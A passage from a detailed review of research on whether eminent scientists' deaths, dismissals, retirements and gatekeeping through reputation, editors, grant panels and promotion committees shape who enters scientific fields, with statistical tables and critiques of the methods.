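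The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions. The increase was concentrated in papers that closely resembled the star's own, and the number of papers at the edges of the subfield hardly rose. But the newcomers drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 13.7 per cent, while the number that cited something from it did not rise. The number that did not cite the star's work rose by 16.4 per cent, twice the increase for papers that did. The newcomers' papers also cited more recent work and were more likely to combine subject headings that indexers had only recently begun to use together.

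Duede and Evans interpret these results as evidence that fields resist ideas that outsiders could have supplied, sometimes until someone dies. The control subfields, where the star was still alive, support part of this, because fewer outsiders entered them despite having the same recent literature to draw on. The comparison does not show that anyone turned outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think the star's standing discouraged outsiders, and found little sign that stars used grant panels or journals to exclude them.

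The outsiders' papers draw on new references and receive many citations, but there is no sign that they overturned the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues used a version of the disruption index that looks only at the papers citing a given paper. If a paper has ten citations, and three of the citing papers ignore its references while seven also cite them, it scores (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4, close to the average of −0.39 in these subfields. The extra papers after a death had mostly middling scores, with no increase among the most disruptive papers or those that most strongly confirmed earlier work. Larrègue and Gingras's objection that the index records citation habits applies here too. Still, the result fits the other evidence, since people who address a subfield's traditional questions have no particular reason to reject its traditional answers.

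The study tests gatekeeping in normal science, not Planck's claim, which was about opponents of a truth. Nobody has shown that these 452 scientists opposed one.

### Weak points in the evidence

The software might have produced the result. PubMed starts from the 100 papers most similar to a given one. If it replaced the papers a dead star would have written with the next most similar ones, non-collaborators would seem to move in even if nobody had changed topic. Azoulay and colleagues found that, after the death, the most distant paper in each subfield was about as similar to the starting paper in the dead stars' subfields as in the controls, so the software had not been adding less similar papers to fill the gap.

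They also rebuilt the subfields with a fixed similarity threshold, so the number of papers in each was not set in advance. The new subfields were much larger, averaging 891 papers. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 12.7 per cent, and this time the increase in the total, 10.3 per cent, was clearly distinguishable from zero. The small and uncertain change in the total found earlier is therefore partly due to defining subfields narrowly. But activity in these larger subfields had begun to rise slightly before the death, which weakens the case that the death caused all of the increase.

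Sudden deaths, which should give the most reliable estimates, pose a more serious problem. According to the appendix, the overall rise in papers by non-collaborators comes mainly from deaths after a long illness, while the rise after sudden deaths is small and imprecise. A footnote in the article says that the core results hold for both kinds of death, but this is true only of highly cited papers, which rose by about 40 per cent in either case. The difference lies in papers with few citations.

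Outsiders found it easier to enter a subfield when its star died after a long illness than when the death was sudden. This suggests that dying stars did not commonly use the time to install their successors, as Azoulay and colleagues had worried they might. Perhaps colleagues learned of the illness and began to plan for a subfield without its leader. Whatever the reason, the rise in highly cited papers is a safer finding than the 8.6 per cent rise in papers by non-collaborators.

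Stars who died at 60 or younger account for most of the effect, and the deaths of older stars made little difference. Planck would not have predicted this, because he was thinking of opponents who die at the end of long careers. Older stars may already have lost their hold on a subject, in which case outsiders would have moved in before the death. If so, fields do change as their leaders age, but a study of deaths will not show it.

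The effect also depends on how one defines eminence. For members of the national academies and investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which pays selected scientists to pursue their own research, the coefficient is only 0.032, with a standard error of 0.052. Azoulay and colleagues call this group "the elite within the elite", but they report that entry rises most after the death of stars with many citations and large grants. Dividing the sample makes each estimate less precise, so some of the difference may be chance.

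It is also unclear whether the star had been holding back a declining subject. Entry rose most in subfields that had been relatively quiet in the five years before the death, where the article describes the star as presiding over an empire that was losing momentum. But Azoulay and colleagues also compared the age of the references in the star's last papers with those in other people's, and they report in the appendix a larger effect where the star was using newer work than everybody else. The typical star in these cases therefore seems to have been at the front of a quiet subfield rather than clinging to an outdated approach, and outsiders may have seen room there once the star had gone. These comparisons show only correlations, because stars did not end up in quiet or busy subfields at random.

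Azoulay and colleagues' main estimate of how much more non-collaborators publish after a star's death is probably too low. They could not identify scientists in industry or at foreign universities, so a star's co-author in Paris would count as a non-collaborator. Collaborators publish less after the death, so counting some of them as non-collaborators would hide part of the rise.

### Other fields and later work

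Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results outside the life sciences, where research usually takes place in medium-sized laboratories that cluster in small, fairly independent subfields. In particle physics, researchers depend on a few huge machines, and the rules about who may use them probably favour insiders when a leader dies. Mathematicians work alone or in very small groups, so a newcomer may not need anyone's permission to begin. In industry, the market influences which approach survives.

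The study tested whether the effects differ in subfields that depend on expensive infrastructure. About 10 per cent of its subfields rely heavily on large clinical trials, which need expensive shared organisations to run them. The effects in those subfields were similar in size to those elsewhere, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether infrastructure makes a difference.

Other economists can check the estimates, since the data are public in *Replication data for: Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reused the data to study how knowledge spreads out of subfields, including those built around the dead stars, and followed the subfields until 2019, thirteen years beyond the original records. But it included a star's death only as a control variable, to keep the death's effect on citations from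 distorting its own results, so it assumed that deaths matter rather than testing whether they do. An independent test would need a different set of deaths, ideally from a field such as chemistry or economics, with subfields drawn by some method other than PubMed's.

### Do stars stay too long?

Azoulay and colleagues have stated their conclusion differently across versions of their paper. In a draft dated July 2015, they answered the question in their title with "Sort of." They were firmer in the working paper, first issued in December 2015 and revised in June 2018, where they wrote in the abstract that star scientists, once in control of their fields, "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long." That sentence is missing from the abstract of a 2017 conference version by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Fons-Rosen, which ends with the barriers that outsiders face. In the abstract published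 in 2019, they wrote that losing a luminary gives a field the chance to evolve in new directions, and in the article's conclusion they declined to draw any concrete policy advice from the results.

The change was justified because the study measures where research goes, not what it is worth. After a star's death, the non-collaborators who entered the subfield did not publish more papers or win more grants overall. Their papers on the star's topics replaced papers they would have written on something else. To conclude that stars stay too long, we would need to know whether the new papers were worth more than the ones they replaced, and what the star and the collaborators would have produced. High citation counts are some evidence of the new papers' worth, but there are no such counts for papers that were never written.

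Some of the displaced papers might otherwise have appeared in the control subfields, which would exaggerate the estimate, as in the invented example of fields A and B. The exaggeration is probably modest, because the newcomers came from all over biomedicine and Azoulay and colleagues removed any control paper that the software linked to the dead star's papers.

A star's control over a subfield may do some good. When a subject is new, shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results, and openness to outsiders could prevent a common approach from forming. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage young scientists to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Most of the extra papers published after a star's death had no famous author, and Azoulay and colleagues argue that some of these little-known scientists will become the next stars, then decline in turn.

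The harsher judgment remains in the appendix, where they argue that stars use their power "for longer than a benevolent social planner might prefer". They support this with the careers of the 5,878 living stars in the control group. These stars' output rose to a peak and then fell, and their output of highly cited papers peaked earlier and fell more steeply. A star who keeps a leading position to the end of a career will therefore hold it for years after his or her best work. But a decline in output cannot by itself keep others away, and if anything it leaves more for them to do.

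One contributor to *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction and blames social factors more than a decline in stars' productivity with age. The results on age at death lend this some support, because the deaths of the oldest stars made the least difference to their fields, when they should have made the most if long lives held fields back.

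## What changes when scientists retire, are expelled or leave collaborators behind

The study of 452 deaths counted papers on the topics each star scientist had worked on, so it could not show whether collaborators who stopped writing on those topics moved on to other work. *Superstar Extinction*, an earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, followed star scientists' collaborators and counted everything they published.

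### What co-authors lose

Azoulay and colleagues began with 10,349 elite life scientists and found 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 had died at 57 on average, and each had about 47 co-authors on the faculty of American medical schools. The data included students and postdoctoral researchers only if they later joined a faculty, so the results mostly concern established colleagues who often ran their own laboratories.

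The researchers paired 5,064 of these co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who had lived, and weighted each paper by how often other scientists cite the journal it appeared in. After the death, the co-authors' weighted output fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the controls. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because the co-authors could no longer start projects with the star. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall is 5.3 per cent, with a range of about 1 to 10 per cent at two standard errors either side. The fall took three or four years to become clear, roughly the length of a grant, whereas grief would be expected to cause an early fall and then a recovery.

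Most of these co-authors were not in the middle of a project with the star. On average, they had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the death. Co-authors with ten or more joint papers did not lose significantly more than the others. Since interrupted projects don't explain the loss, Azoulay and colleagues tested several other explanations by examining which co-authors lost most. In the table, a negative number means a larger loss than other co-authors suffered.

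| Co-authors compared with the rest | Extra effect of the death | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Star had recently sat on an NIH grant panel | +0.042 | 0.064 |
| Star was in the top quarter for linking other elite scientists | −0.031 | 0.046 |
| Co-author had trained under the star | +0.056 | 0.069 |
| Co-author worked at the same institution | +0.042 | 0.043 |
| Co-author was in the top quarter for overlap with the star's topics | −0.115 | 0.059 |
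| Star was in the top quarter for citations | −0.082 | 0.047 |
| Star was in the top quarter for NIH funding | −0.026 | 0.050 |

If stars mainly helped their friends to grants and introductions, the co-authors of well-connected stars and the stars' own former students should have lost most. They did not, and Azoulay and colleagues concluded that what co-authors had lost was a source of ideas. Co-authors who worked on the star's own topics lost about 17 per cent of their output by these coefficients, against 6 or 7 per cent for the rest. (The article's text gives 12.2 per cent for the first group, which seems to be a slip in converting the coefficient.)

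The evidence against gatekeeping is weaker than it looks. Only 4.5 per cent of the stars, or five people, had sat on a grant panel in the five years before they died, and the estimate for their co-authors does not rule out an extra loss as large as the average one. Azoulay and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no measure of influence over journals. The evidence for ideas as the explanation is only somewhat stronger, since the result for shared topics is just statistically significant at the usual threshold and the one for citations is not. Both results point the same way, though, and a star's funding mattered much less than his or her citations.

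The estimate also shrank in later versions. In a December 2007 draft covering 137 stars, Azoulay and colleagues put the decline at 8 to 18 per cent. A year later, with 161 stars, they put it at 5 to 10 per cent, and in the version restricted to 112 sudden deaths it is 5 to 8 per cent. The loss was largest for co-authors early in their careers and was indistinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years past their final degree.

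### Partners who were not stars

Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of "humdrum" co-authors to have smaller effects. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, studied people much closer to that description. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, having applied for only 2.5 patents on average. They matched each one with a living inventor who had the same year of birth and number of applications, then compared 14,150 people who had lost a co-inventor with 13,350 who had not.

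Eight years later, the inventors whose co-inventor had died earned 4 per cent less than the others, about half of what a year of schooling adds to earnings. Their patent count, weighted by citations, was 15 per cent lower. Jaravel and colleagues looked for similar losses among the dead inventor's coworkers and among the co-inventors of co-inventors, and ruled out disruption at the firm and wider network effects as the main cause.

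The more two inventors had worked together, the more the survivor lost, whereas closeness had not mattered for the stars' co-authors. Most of the missing patents were ones the pair would have produced jointly. Jaravel and colleagues argue that partners learn how to work with each other over several projects, so a new partner cannot immediately replace the old one. Inventors also tend to stay with people they know. Among those who had not lost a partner, new co-inventors accounted for only a quarter of later patents.

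A group can suffer badly when someone leaves, even if that person was neither eminent nor a source of unusual ideas. A fall in output after a leader's departure is therefore poor evidence that the leader's approach was right, because disrupting established working relationships would cause the same fall even if the approach were wrong.

The death of an eminent scientist disrupts collaborators' networks less than their output. In *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2011) mapped who wrote papers with whom around 21 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly, covering the five years before and after each death. The average number of links among each scientist and their recent collaborators fell from 28 to fewer than 5, but networks around eminent scientists who had not died thinned out in much the same way. Fewer than one in five scientific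 collaborations last more than a year, so most of those links would have lapsed anyway. Meanwhile, the former collaborators found new partners, and the wider network around them grew.

Liu and colleagues studied only 21 deaths, so they could have detected only a large effect. One of their tests checked only whether the change in each dead star's network fell within the range of changes among 77 living scientists, which is easy to pass. Their result does fit *Superstar Extinction* on one point. People find new collaborators fairly readily, but they do not fully replace what they got from the star.

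### The scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

Scientists who are expelled, unlike those who die, can continue their research elsewhere. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. In *Quality Matters*, the economist Waldinger (2010) counts 41 mathematicians dismissed in 1933 and 1934, or 18 per cent of all those with the right to teach mathematics at a German university. They included John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost more than half its mathematicians, while some departments lost none because the law affected nobody they employed.

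The Nazi government dismissed scholars for their ancestry or politics, so departments did not lose people because their mathematics was in decline. Most of those dismissed left Germany at once, which made it almost impossible for them to keep supervising their students unofficially. Waldinger could therefore use a difference-in-differences design to compare departments before and after the dismissals, and he did so separately for students, colleagues and whole departments.

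The dismissals harmed students' careers. Waldinger had records of everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and followed them to the end of their careers, in some cases into the 1980s. He measured a department's quality by the average citations of its professors. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between departments, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per former student. Students in departments that lost their best professors saw corresponding declines. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the dismissals did the most harm to students whose supervisors were highly cited.

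Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2011) found no sign that established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts became less productive after losing colleagues from their own university, even very good ones. The abstract of an earlier version reported that professors did depend heavily on the quality of their co-authors, wherever the co-authors worked. Similarly, in *Superstar Extinction*, co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more output than those elsewhere. Professors already have networks outside their departments, which doctoral students usually lack.

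*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered.

Suppose a department has ten professors. Two write five papers a year each and eight write one each, for a total of 18. The government expels the two. The other eight keep publishing at the same rate, but if the department fills the vacant posts with people who write one paper each, its total settles at 10. Waldinger told Clarivate, a company that sells research data, that roughly this happened after departments lost their stars, and that "the quality of hires collapses and does not recover". He said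 this might be because the remaining professors could no longer recognise good people, or because good people no longer wanted to come.

These departments did not open up to better newcomers as the biomedical subfields did after a star's death. Anyone can write a paper on a dead scientist's topic, but a department's remaining members choose who joins it. The German case may also be a poor guide to laboratory science today. In a summary for the Impact of Social Sciences blog, Waldinger warned that research now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so buildings and machines may matter more than they did in the 1930s.

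### More eminent competitors instead of fewer

If a star's departure draws outsiders into a subject, the arrival of stars should push people out of it. George Borjas and Kirk Doran tested this by studying what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from the West and was much stronger in some branches than in others. Americans working in the branches where the Soviets excelled suddenly had many more able new competitors than Americans in other branches.

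In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran reported that Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities became less productive after 1992 than other American mathematicians. The affected Americans were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper. Papers by Soviet émigrés roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), they found that Americans had moved away from the branches that received many émigrés, rather than towards those branches to learn from the newcomers.

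The émigrés had no seats on American grant panels and had not trained the Americans who made way for them, so gatekeeping by the newcomers did not drive the Americans away. Posts and journal pages in mathematics were limited, and a mathematician who expects to come second has a good reason to work on something else. The same expectation may have kept some outsiders away from the biomedical subfields until the star died. The comparison is imperfect, because the arrival of hundreds of people in a tight job market is a bigger shock than one person's death.

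### Retirement and term limits

Retirement is the most common way for a senior scientist to leave a post and the hardest to study, since professors usually choose the date themselves. The end of mandatory retirement at 70 for American professors in 1994 gave researchers their best opportunity so far to study it. In *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?* (2002), Orley Ashenfelter and David Card used records of older professors at 104 colleges and universities. Fewer than one in ten professors teaching at 70 were still teaching two years later under the old rule, compared with about half after it ended. Retirement rates at 70 and 71 fell to about the rate at 69.

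The rule had therefore been forcing out people who wanted to stay, and ending it kept them in posts that would otherwise have gone to younger people. Ashenfelter and Card measured how long professors stayed but not how their fields changed. Evidence from the life sciences suggests that the effect on fields was small, since the deaths of stars over 60 made little difference to who entered their subfields. A retired professor may also go on refereeing, advising and publishing for years, so retirement should change a field less than a death at the same age.

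Term limits would remove scientists from leadership without removing them from research, which is closer to what critics of entrenched leaders want. In 2019 the NIH announced a twelve-year limit for the chiefs of laboratories and branches on its own campus. Because the limit covers every chief, a study of its effects would have no comparison group unless it compared chiefs who reach the limit at different times.

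It is similarly hard to tell whether funds for younger researchers lead to new kinds of work. In 2017 the NIH proposed a cap on the grant support that any one scientist could hold. After protests it dropped the idea within weeks and set aside money for early-career applicants instead. Counting new grant holders can show that money reached younger people, but not whether they used it for work their elders would not have funded. A young applicant who needs an established panel's approval has reason to propose something the panel already likes.

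### A minority theory without its protectors

Minority theories also have eminent defenders and may depend on them more than dominant theories do, although departures are usually discussed as a problem for the dominant approach. Martín López-Corredoira, an astrophysicist in the Canary Islands, thinks a rival of the Big Bang was hurt by losing such defenders. His *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2014) is a participant's complaint, and he posted a version that restores sentences the journal's editors and referees had asked him to remove.

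The British astronomer Fred Hoyle and, independently, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed the steady-state theory in 1948. They held that the universe expands but had no beginning, and that new matter constantly appears and forms new galaxies to replace those that move away. The theory competed with the Big Bang on fairly equal terms through the 1950s. It lost ground in the 1960s because it could not explain the large number of distant radio sources or, most importantly, the faint microwave radiation that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found in 1965 coming from every direction.

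In 1993 Hoyle, Geoffrey Burbidge and Jayant Narlikar brought the theory back in a modified form, the quasi-steady-state cosmology. The size of the universe, a, now changes with time as

a(t) ∝ e^(t/P) × [1 + η cos(2πθ(t)/Q)].

The exponential gives steady growth on a timescale P of about a trillion years. The cosine adds cycles of expansion and contraction, with η setting their size and Q their length, while θ(t) is nearly proportional to time. Matter appears only when the universe is smallest in each cycle. The microwaves are old starlight that needle-shaped grains of carbon and iron have absorbed and re-emitted at longer wavelengths.

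López-Corredoira concedes that nobody has direct proof of these needles, and that the alternatives to the Big Bang have "more severe" difficulties than the Big Bang itself. The first version of the rival theory allowed no galaxy with a redshift above 5 (redshift is the stretching of light that astronomers use to judge distance), though its parameters could be changed if astronomers found one. He replies that supporters of the Big Bang have also added dark matter, dark energy and other components to fit new data, and that cosmologists condemn rival theories for changes they forgive in the standard one.

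Hoyle died in 2001 and Burbidge, a former editor of the most influential review journal in astronomy, died in 2010. In 2011 López-Corredoira proposed a winter school for young researchers on different approaches to cosmology. His institute ranked it first among the proposals, and he agreed to include more orthodox speakers. The head of research then vetoed five of the unorthodox speakers. He wrote in an e-mail that Narlikar was "totally marginal and the theory is dead", and suggested inviting Simon White, a leading orthodox cosmologist, to explain why the theory did not work. López-Corredoira insisted on keeping at least two of the five, and the institute turned his proposal down. López-Corredoira's explanation is that there was "no living sacred cow to respect" once Hoyle and Burbidge had died.

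One e-mail is not enough evidence for that explanation. Narlikar, a founder of the theory, was still alive, so if anything protected it before 2010, it was Burbidge's position and Hoyle's fame rather than simply having a living founder. The same official vetoed Halton Arp, a well-known critic of the standard view of redshifts who was also still alive. López-Corredoira does not record how often conference organisers invited Narlikar while his co-authors were alive. To test the claim, one would count invitations, papers and citations for the theory before and after each death, and compare them with those for another minority theory whose leaders had survived.

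The timing also counts against it. Most astronomers had abandoned the original steady-state theory by the late 1960s, when Hoyle was in his fifties and one of the most famous scientists in Britain. His standing could not save the theory after the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, although it probably got the later version more of a hearing than an unknown astronomer would have received. The philosopher Jesús Mosterín, whom López-Corredoira quotes and disagrees with, wrote in 1989 that the Big Bang was "the model no one wanted" and that observations had forced it on everyone.

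López-Corredoira calls that view naive and says he has seen no paper in the past decade that irrefutably demolished the quasi-steady-state theory. But scientists seldom write such papers about theories that few of them hold. A theory would disappear from conference programmes in the same way whether everybody had good reason to drop it or it had lost its last powerful supporters. Planck's principle does not distinguish these cases either, since the opponents who die out may be defending a theory that deserved more attention.

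## How reputation, close networks and control of grants keep outsiders away

The official who vetoed speakers at López-Corredoira's winter school gave his reasons in an e-mail, but most exclusion leaves no such record and may not even need a veto. Azoulay and colleagues examined why outsiders entered a subfield after its star scientist died, and found that hardly any of the stars had been in a position to block anyone. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel, and another three had edited a journal. Leaving those six out barely changed the results.

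This evidence is limited because the five-year window misses stars who held such posts earlier, and the data do not include anonymous refereeing or private advice to panel members. Still, the few stars recorded in such posts could not have caused a rise across thousands of subfields. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked at barriers that can exist even when the star holds no office.

### Reputation

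If outsiders avoid a subject because they don't want to compete with its leading figure, more of them should enter after a very eminent star dies than after a lesser one does. Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median on four measures and estimated the effect of a star's death separately for each half. The table gives the coefficients for papers by non-collaborators, with standard errors in brackets.

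| Subfields split by | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 0.036 (0.042) | 0.125 (0.040) |
| Star's NIH funding | 0.014 (0.040) | 0.162 (0.052) |
| Star's number of papers | 0.059 (0.037) | 0.116 (0.050) |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 0.063 (0.031) | 0.123 (0.045) |

After the death of a star with above-median citations, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent. After the deaths of other stars, they rose by about 4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other three splits show the same pattern. Judging by the standard errors, the difference between the halves is fairly clear for funding but could be due to chance for citations.

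Azoulay and colleagues concluded that a pre-eminent scholar's presence alone is enough to deter outsiders. As a possible example, Danielle Li, an economist who studies grant review, told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural college may decide not to enter a very "clubby" field. Researchers who count rejections would miss this effect, because nobody turned the student down.

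The same figures would appear if these stars had been solving their subjects' problems so quickly that outsiders had little to work on until the stars died. Fame alone is a poor explanation, because entry by outsiders rose little after the deaths of national academy members and Howard Hughes investigators. Grants and citations may matter because they reflect how much work a star was doing in the subject.

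### Close-knit subfields

Azoulay and colleagues asked why outsiders entered some subfields more than others after a star scientist died. They limited this analysis to the subfields of stars with above-median citations, since few outsiders had entered the rest. They expected entry to be harder where researchers agreed closely on questions and methods (intellectual coherence) or mostly wrote papers with one another (social coherence).

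They measured intellectual coherence in two ways. First, they used PubMed's similarity scores to rank the papers published before the star's death by how closely they resembled the star's paper at the centre of the subfield, and took the score of the 25th. A score of 0.8 would mean that at least 25 papers closely resemble the star's, while 0.4 would mean that similarity falls off quickly. The average was 0.60. The second measure was the share of references, in papers from the five years before the death, that cited work in the same subfield. It averaged only 5 per cent because the subfields are so small.

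The measure of social coherence was the clustering coefficient of the co-authorship network:

clustering coefficient = closed triplets / all triplets.

A triplet is a set of three authors with at least two co-authorship links between them. It is closed if all three pairs have written together and open if one pair has not. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have all written with one another, while Dev has written only with Carla. Ana, Ben and Carla form a closed triplet. Dev and Carla form an open triplet with Ana and another with Ben, so one of the three triplets is closed and the coefficient is 1/3. If Dev also wrote with Ana and Ben, the coefficient would rise to 1.

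Papers by non-collaborators rose more in the less coherent subfields on all three measures of coherence. When Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields by similarity, the rise was 22 per cent in the less coherent ones and 7 per cent in the others. The figures were 17 and 10 per cent by references, and 14 and 7 per cent by clustering. They report that none of these differences is statistically significant, although the printed standard errors suggest that the one for similarity is borderline. Three results in the same direction are somewhat more persuasive than one, but the measures probably overlap, since people who write papers together also tend to cite one another. In the abstract of their working paper, they wrote without qualification that intellectual and social barriers "impede entry". The published article calls the evidence tentative, which is more accurate.

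Researchers may also agree closely because they have settled the main questions. Outsiders would then find little to add even if insiders welcomed them, so close agreement is not necessarily an unfair barrier.

### Collaborators left in influential posts

A star who never sat on a grant panel may have worked with people who did. Azoulay and colleagues counted how many of each star's collaborators had served on an NIH panel in the five years before the star's death. Where few had, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14 per cent after the death (coefficient 0.134). Where many had, the estimate is a fall of 7.5 per cent (coefficient −0.078), but its standard error is 0.095, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 24 per cent to a rise of about 12 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because only 1,552 of the 16,890 subfields in the comparison, which include those of living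 stars, are in the second group.

Azoulay and colleagues could not get lists of journal editorial boards covering 30 years, so they counted the editorials and comments that the star's collaborators had written as a substitute. When they tested this measure on the stars themselves, every star who had written five or more editorials had been an editor, but they found only two editors among the 16 who had written one to four. The coefficient was 0.147 where collaborators had written few editorials and 0.086 where they had written many. It was also higher where collaborators held a smaller share of the subfield's NIH funding (0.174) than where they held a larger share (0.084).

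These results are again only correlations, because the collaborators did not get their posts at random. The NIH tends to invite people onto panels because their work is good and their subject matters. A subfield with several panel members may therefore be strong and well staffed, and so hard for outsiders to enter even if every panel were fair. Azoulay told the American Economic Association that "the blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow," though his data are stronger evidence that people stay away than that anyone blocks them.

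To show that influential friends matter, a study needs a change in who holds influence that is unrelated to the merit of the work. Turnover among editors and random selection of committee members provide such changes.

### Journal editors and their colleagues

Connected people do better in almost every setting economists have studied. It is harder to tell whether this is because insiders favour them or because insiders know more about their work. Citations can help distinguish the two explanations. Connected papers should later be cited less than others if editors accept weak papers as favours, and more if editors use inside knowledge to pick good ones.

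In *Networks and Productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2012) examined more than 50,000 articles published since 1955 in 30 economics and finance journals. They compared how much a university's staff published in a journal while a colleague edited it with how much they published there at other times. Strong departments supply both editors and articles, which explained most of the roughly 1.4 extra papers a year found in a simple comparison. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gain was 0.33 papers a year against an average of 0.35, so output roughly doubled. The gain largely disappeared when the editor stepped down. In finance, an editor's colleagues published no more than usual in the other leading journals during the same years.

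Papers by an editor's colleagues or past co-authors were cited more than others in the same journal and year. The advantage was about 9 per cent after Brogaard and colleagues controlled for the identity of the 500 most prolific authors. In the five leading general economics journals, neither the number of extra papers from these connected authors nor their extra citations could be distinguished from zero under the strictest comparison, so we can say at most that their papers there were no worse.

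Brogaard and colleagues explain this with a small model. An editor chooses between safe papers, each worth q, and unusual ones. A proportion p of the unusual papers are breakthroughs worth Q, and the rest are worthless. The editor gets a hint about each unusual paper, which is right with probability x. If the hint is favourable, the paper's expected value is

Q × px / [px + (1 − p)(1 − x)].

Suppose that one unusual paper in five is a breakthrough worth 10, the rest are worth nothing, and a safe paper is worth 5. When an editor judges whether a stranger's unusual paper is a breakthrough, the judgement is right 60 per cent of the time. A favourable judgement therefore gives the paper an expected value of 2.7, and the editor prefers a safe one. The editor knows a colleague's work better and judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time. A favourable judgement then gives the paper an expected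 value of 6.9, and the editor accepts it.

This editor improves the journal without doing anyone a favour, but never accepts a stranger's breakthrough, even with a favourable hint. In this model, an outsider with an unusual idea fares as badly under a conscientious editor as under a corrupt one, so evidence that connected papers are good does not show that outsiders had a fair chance.

Later work has questioned whether the connected papers are good. *Network effects or rent extraction* (2022) studied the editorial boards of 106 economics journals between 1990 and 2011, and estimated that board members themselves had written or co-written 73 per cent of the extra papers from their departments. The papers that board members wrote alone for their own journals received significantly fewer citations, and there was no evidence that board members had discovered good work by colleagues that would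 otherwise have gone unpublished. Brogaard and colleagues had reported that removing editors' own papers changed virtually nothing, but they counted only a journal's few editors. A whole board is usually much larger, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Carrell, Figlio and Lusher studied decisions on submitted papers, including rejected ones. Authors were more likely to get past the editor's first screening if they had attended the same doctoral programme as the editor, had worked with the editor or were close to the editor in the co-authorship network. Reviewers were also more favourable to former colleagues and to people from their own doctoral programme. Carrell and colleagues found some evidence that published papers with closer ties to the editor later received fewer citations. On balance, the evidence from economics now suggests that journals hold insiders to a lower standard,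 most clearly where board members publish in their own journals.

### Grant reviewers

Grants matter more than journals to a laboratory scientist, who can submit a rejected paper elsewhere but may have no other source of money. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines the NIH panels that Azoulay and colleagues had in mind, and counts an applicant as connected to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work.

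Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence over a panel's decisions than temporary ones. Simply comparing applicants who had been cited by a panel member with those who had not would mislead, because good scientists get more citations. In the appendix, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, she reports that the applicants she compared were of statistically similar quality, so a difference in their success is more likely to reflect influence than merit.

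A biased reviewer helps connected applicants whether their projects are good or bad, while an expert reviewer is better at telling the two apart. Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Allowing only impartial reviewers on panels might therefore lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds.

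The net benefit to the NIH does not help an outsider, who has no reviewer on the panel who favours them or knows their work well. Citation is the tie between researchers that is most relevant to an entrenched paradigm, because people usually cite work on their own questions, often done with methods they accept. A shared employer or doctoral programme is a weaker sign of shared views.

Li's comparison covers only people who applied. She told Love, who wrote about the research for Kellogg Insight, that scientists who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. Panel decisions cannot show how many good projects scientists never proposed, so even a perfect measure of reviewers' bias would understate the total effect of their preferences.

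### Promotion committees

For some years, Spain chose professors through national examinations and picked the committee members by lottery. Two equally well-connected candidates could therefore, by luck, face different committees, one with an old acquaintance on it and the other made up of strangers. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) used the lottery to measure how much knowing a committee member helped a candidate. They report in the discussion paper that having a co-author or doctoral adviser on the committee helped as much as an increase of one standard deviation in research output. A weaker tie, such as to someone who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped a quarter as much.

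Whether the connected candidates were better depended on how strong the tie was. In the October 2012 draft, Zinovyeva and Bagues reported that people promoted through a weak tie went on to be more productive than others who were promoted, while those with a strong tie had worse research records. In the published version they concluded that bias outweighed information when the evaluator was the candidate's adviser, colleague or co-author. An adviser presumably knows more about a candidate than a thesis examiner does, but also has more to gain from the candidate's success. The results suggest that the most useful evaluator is one who knows the candidate moderately well but has little loyalty to them. *Promotion through Connections* (2017), which used a different method to study promotions in Spain and Italy, also found that connections may both convey information and attract favours.

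### Elections to China's academies

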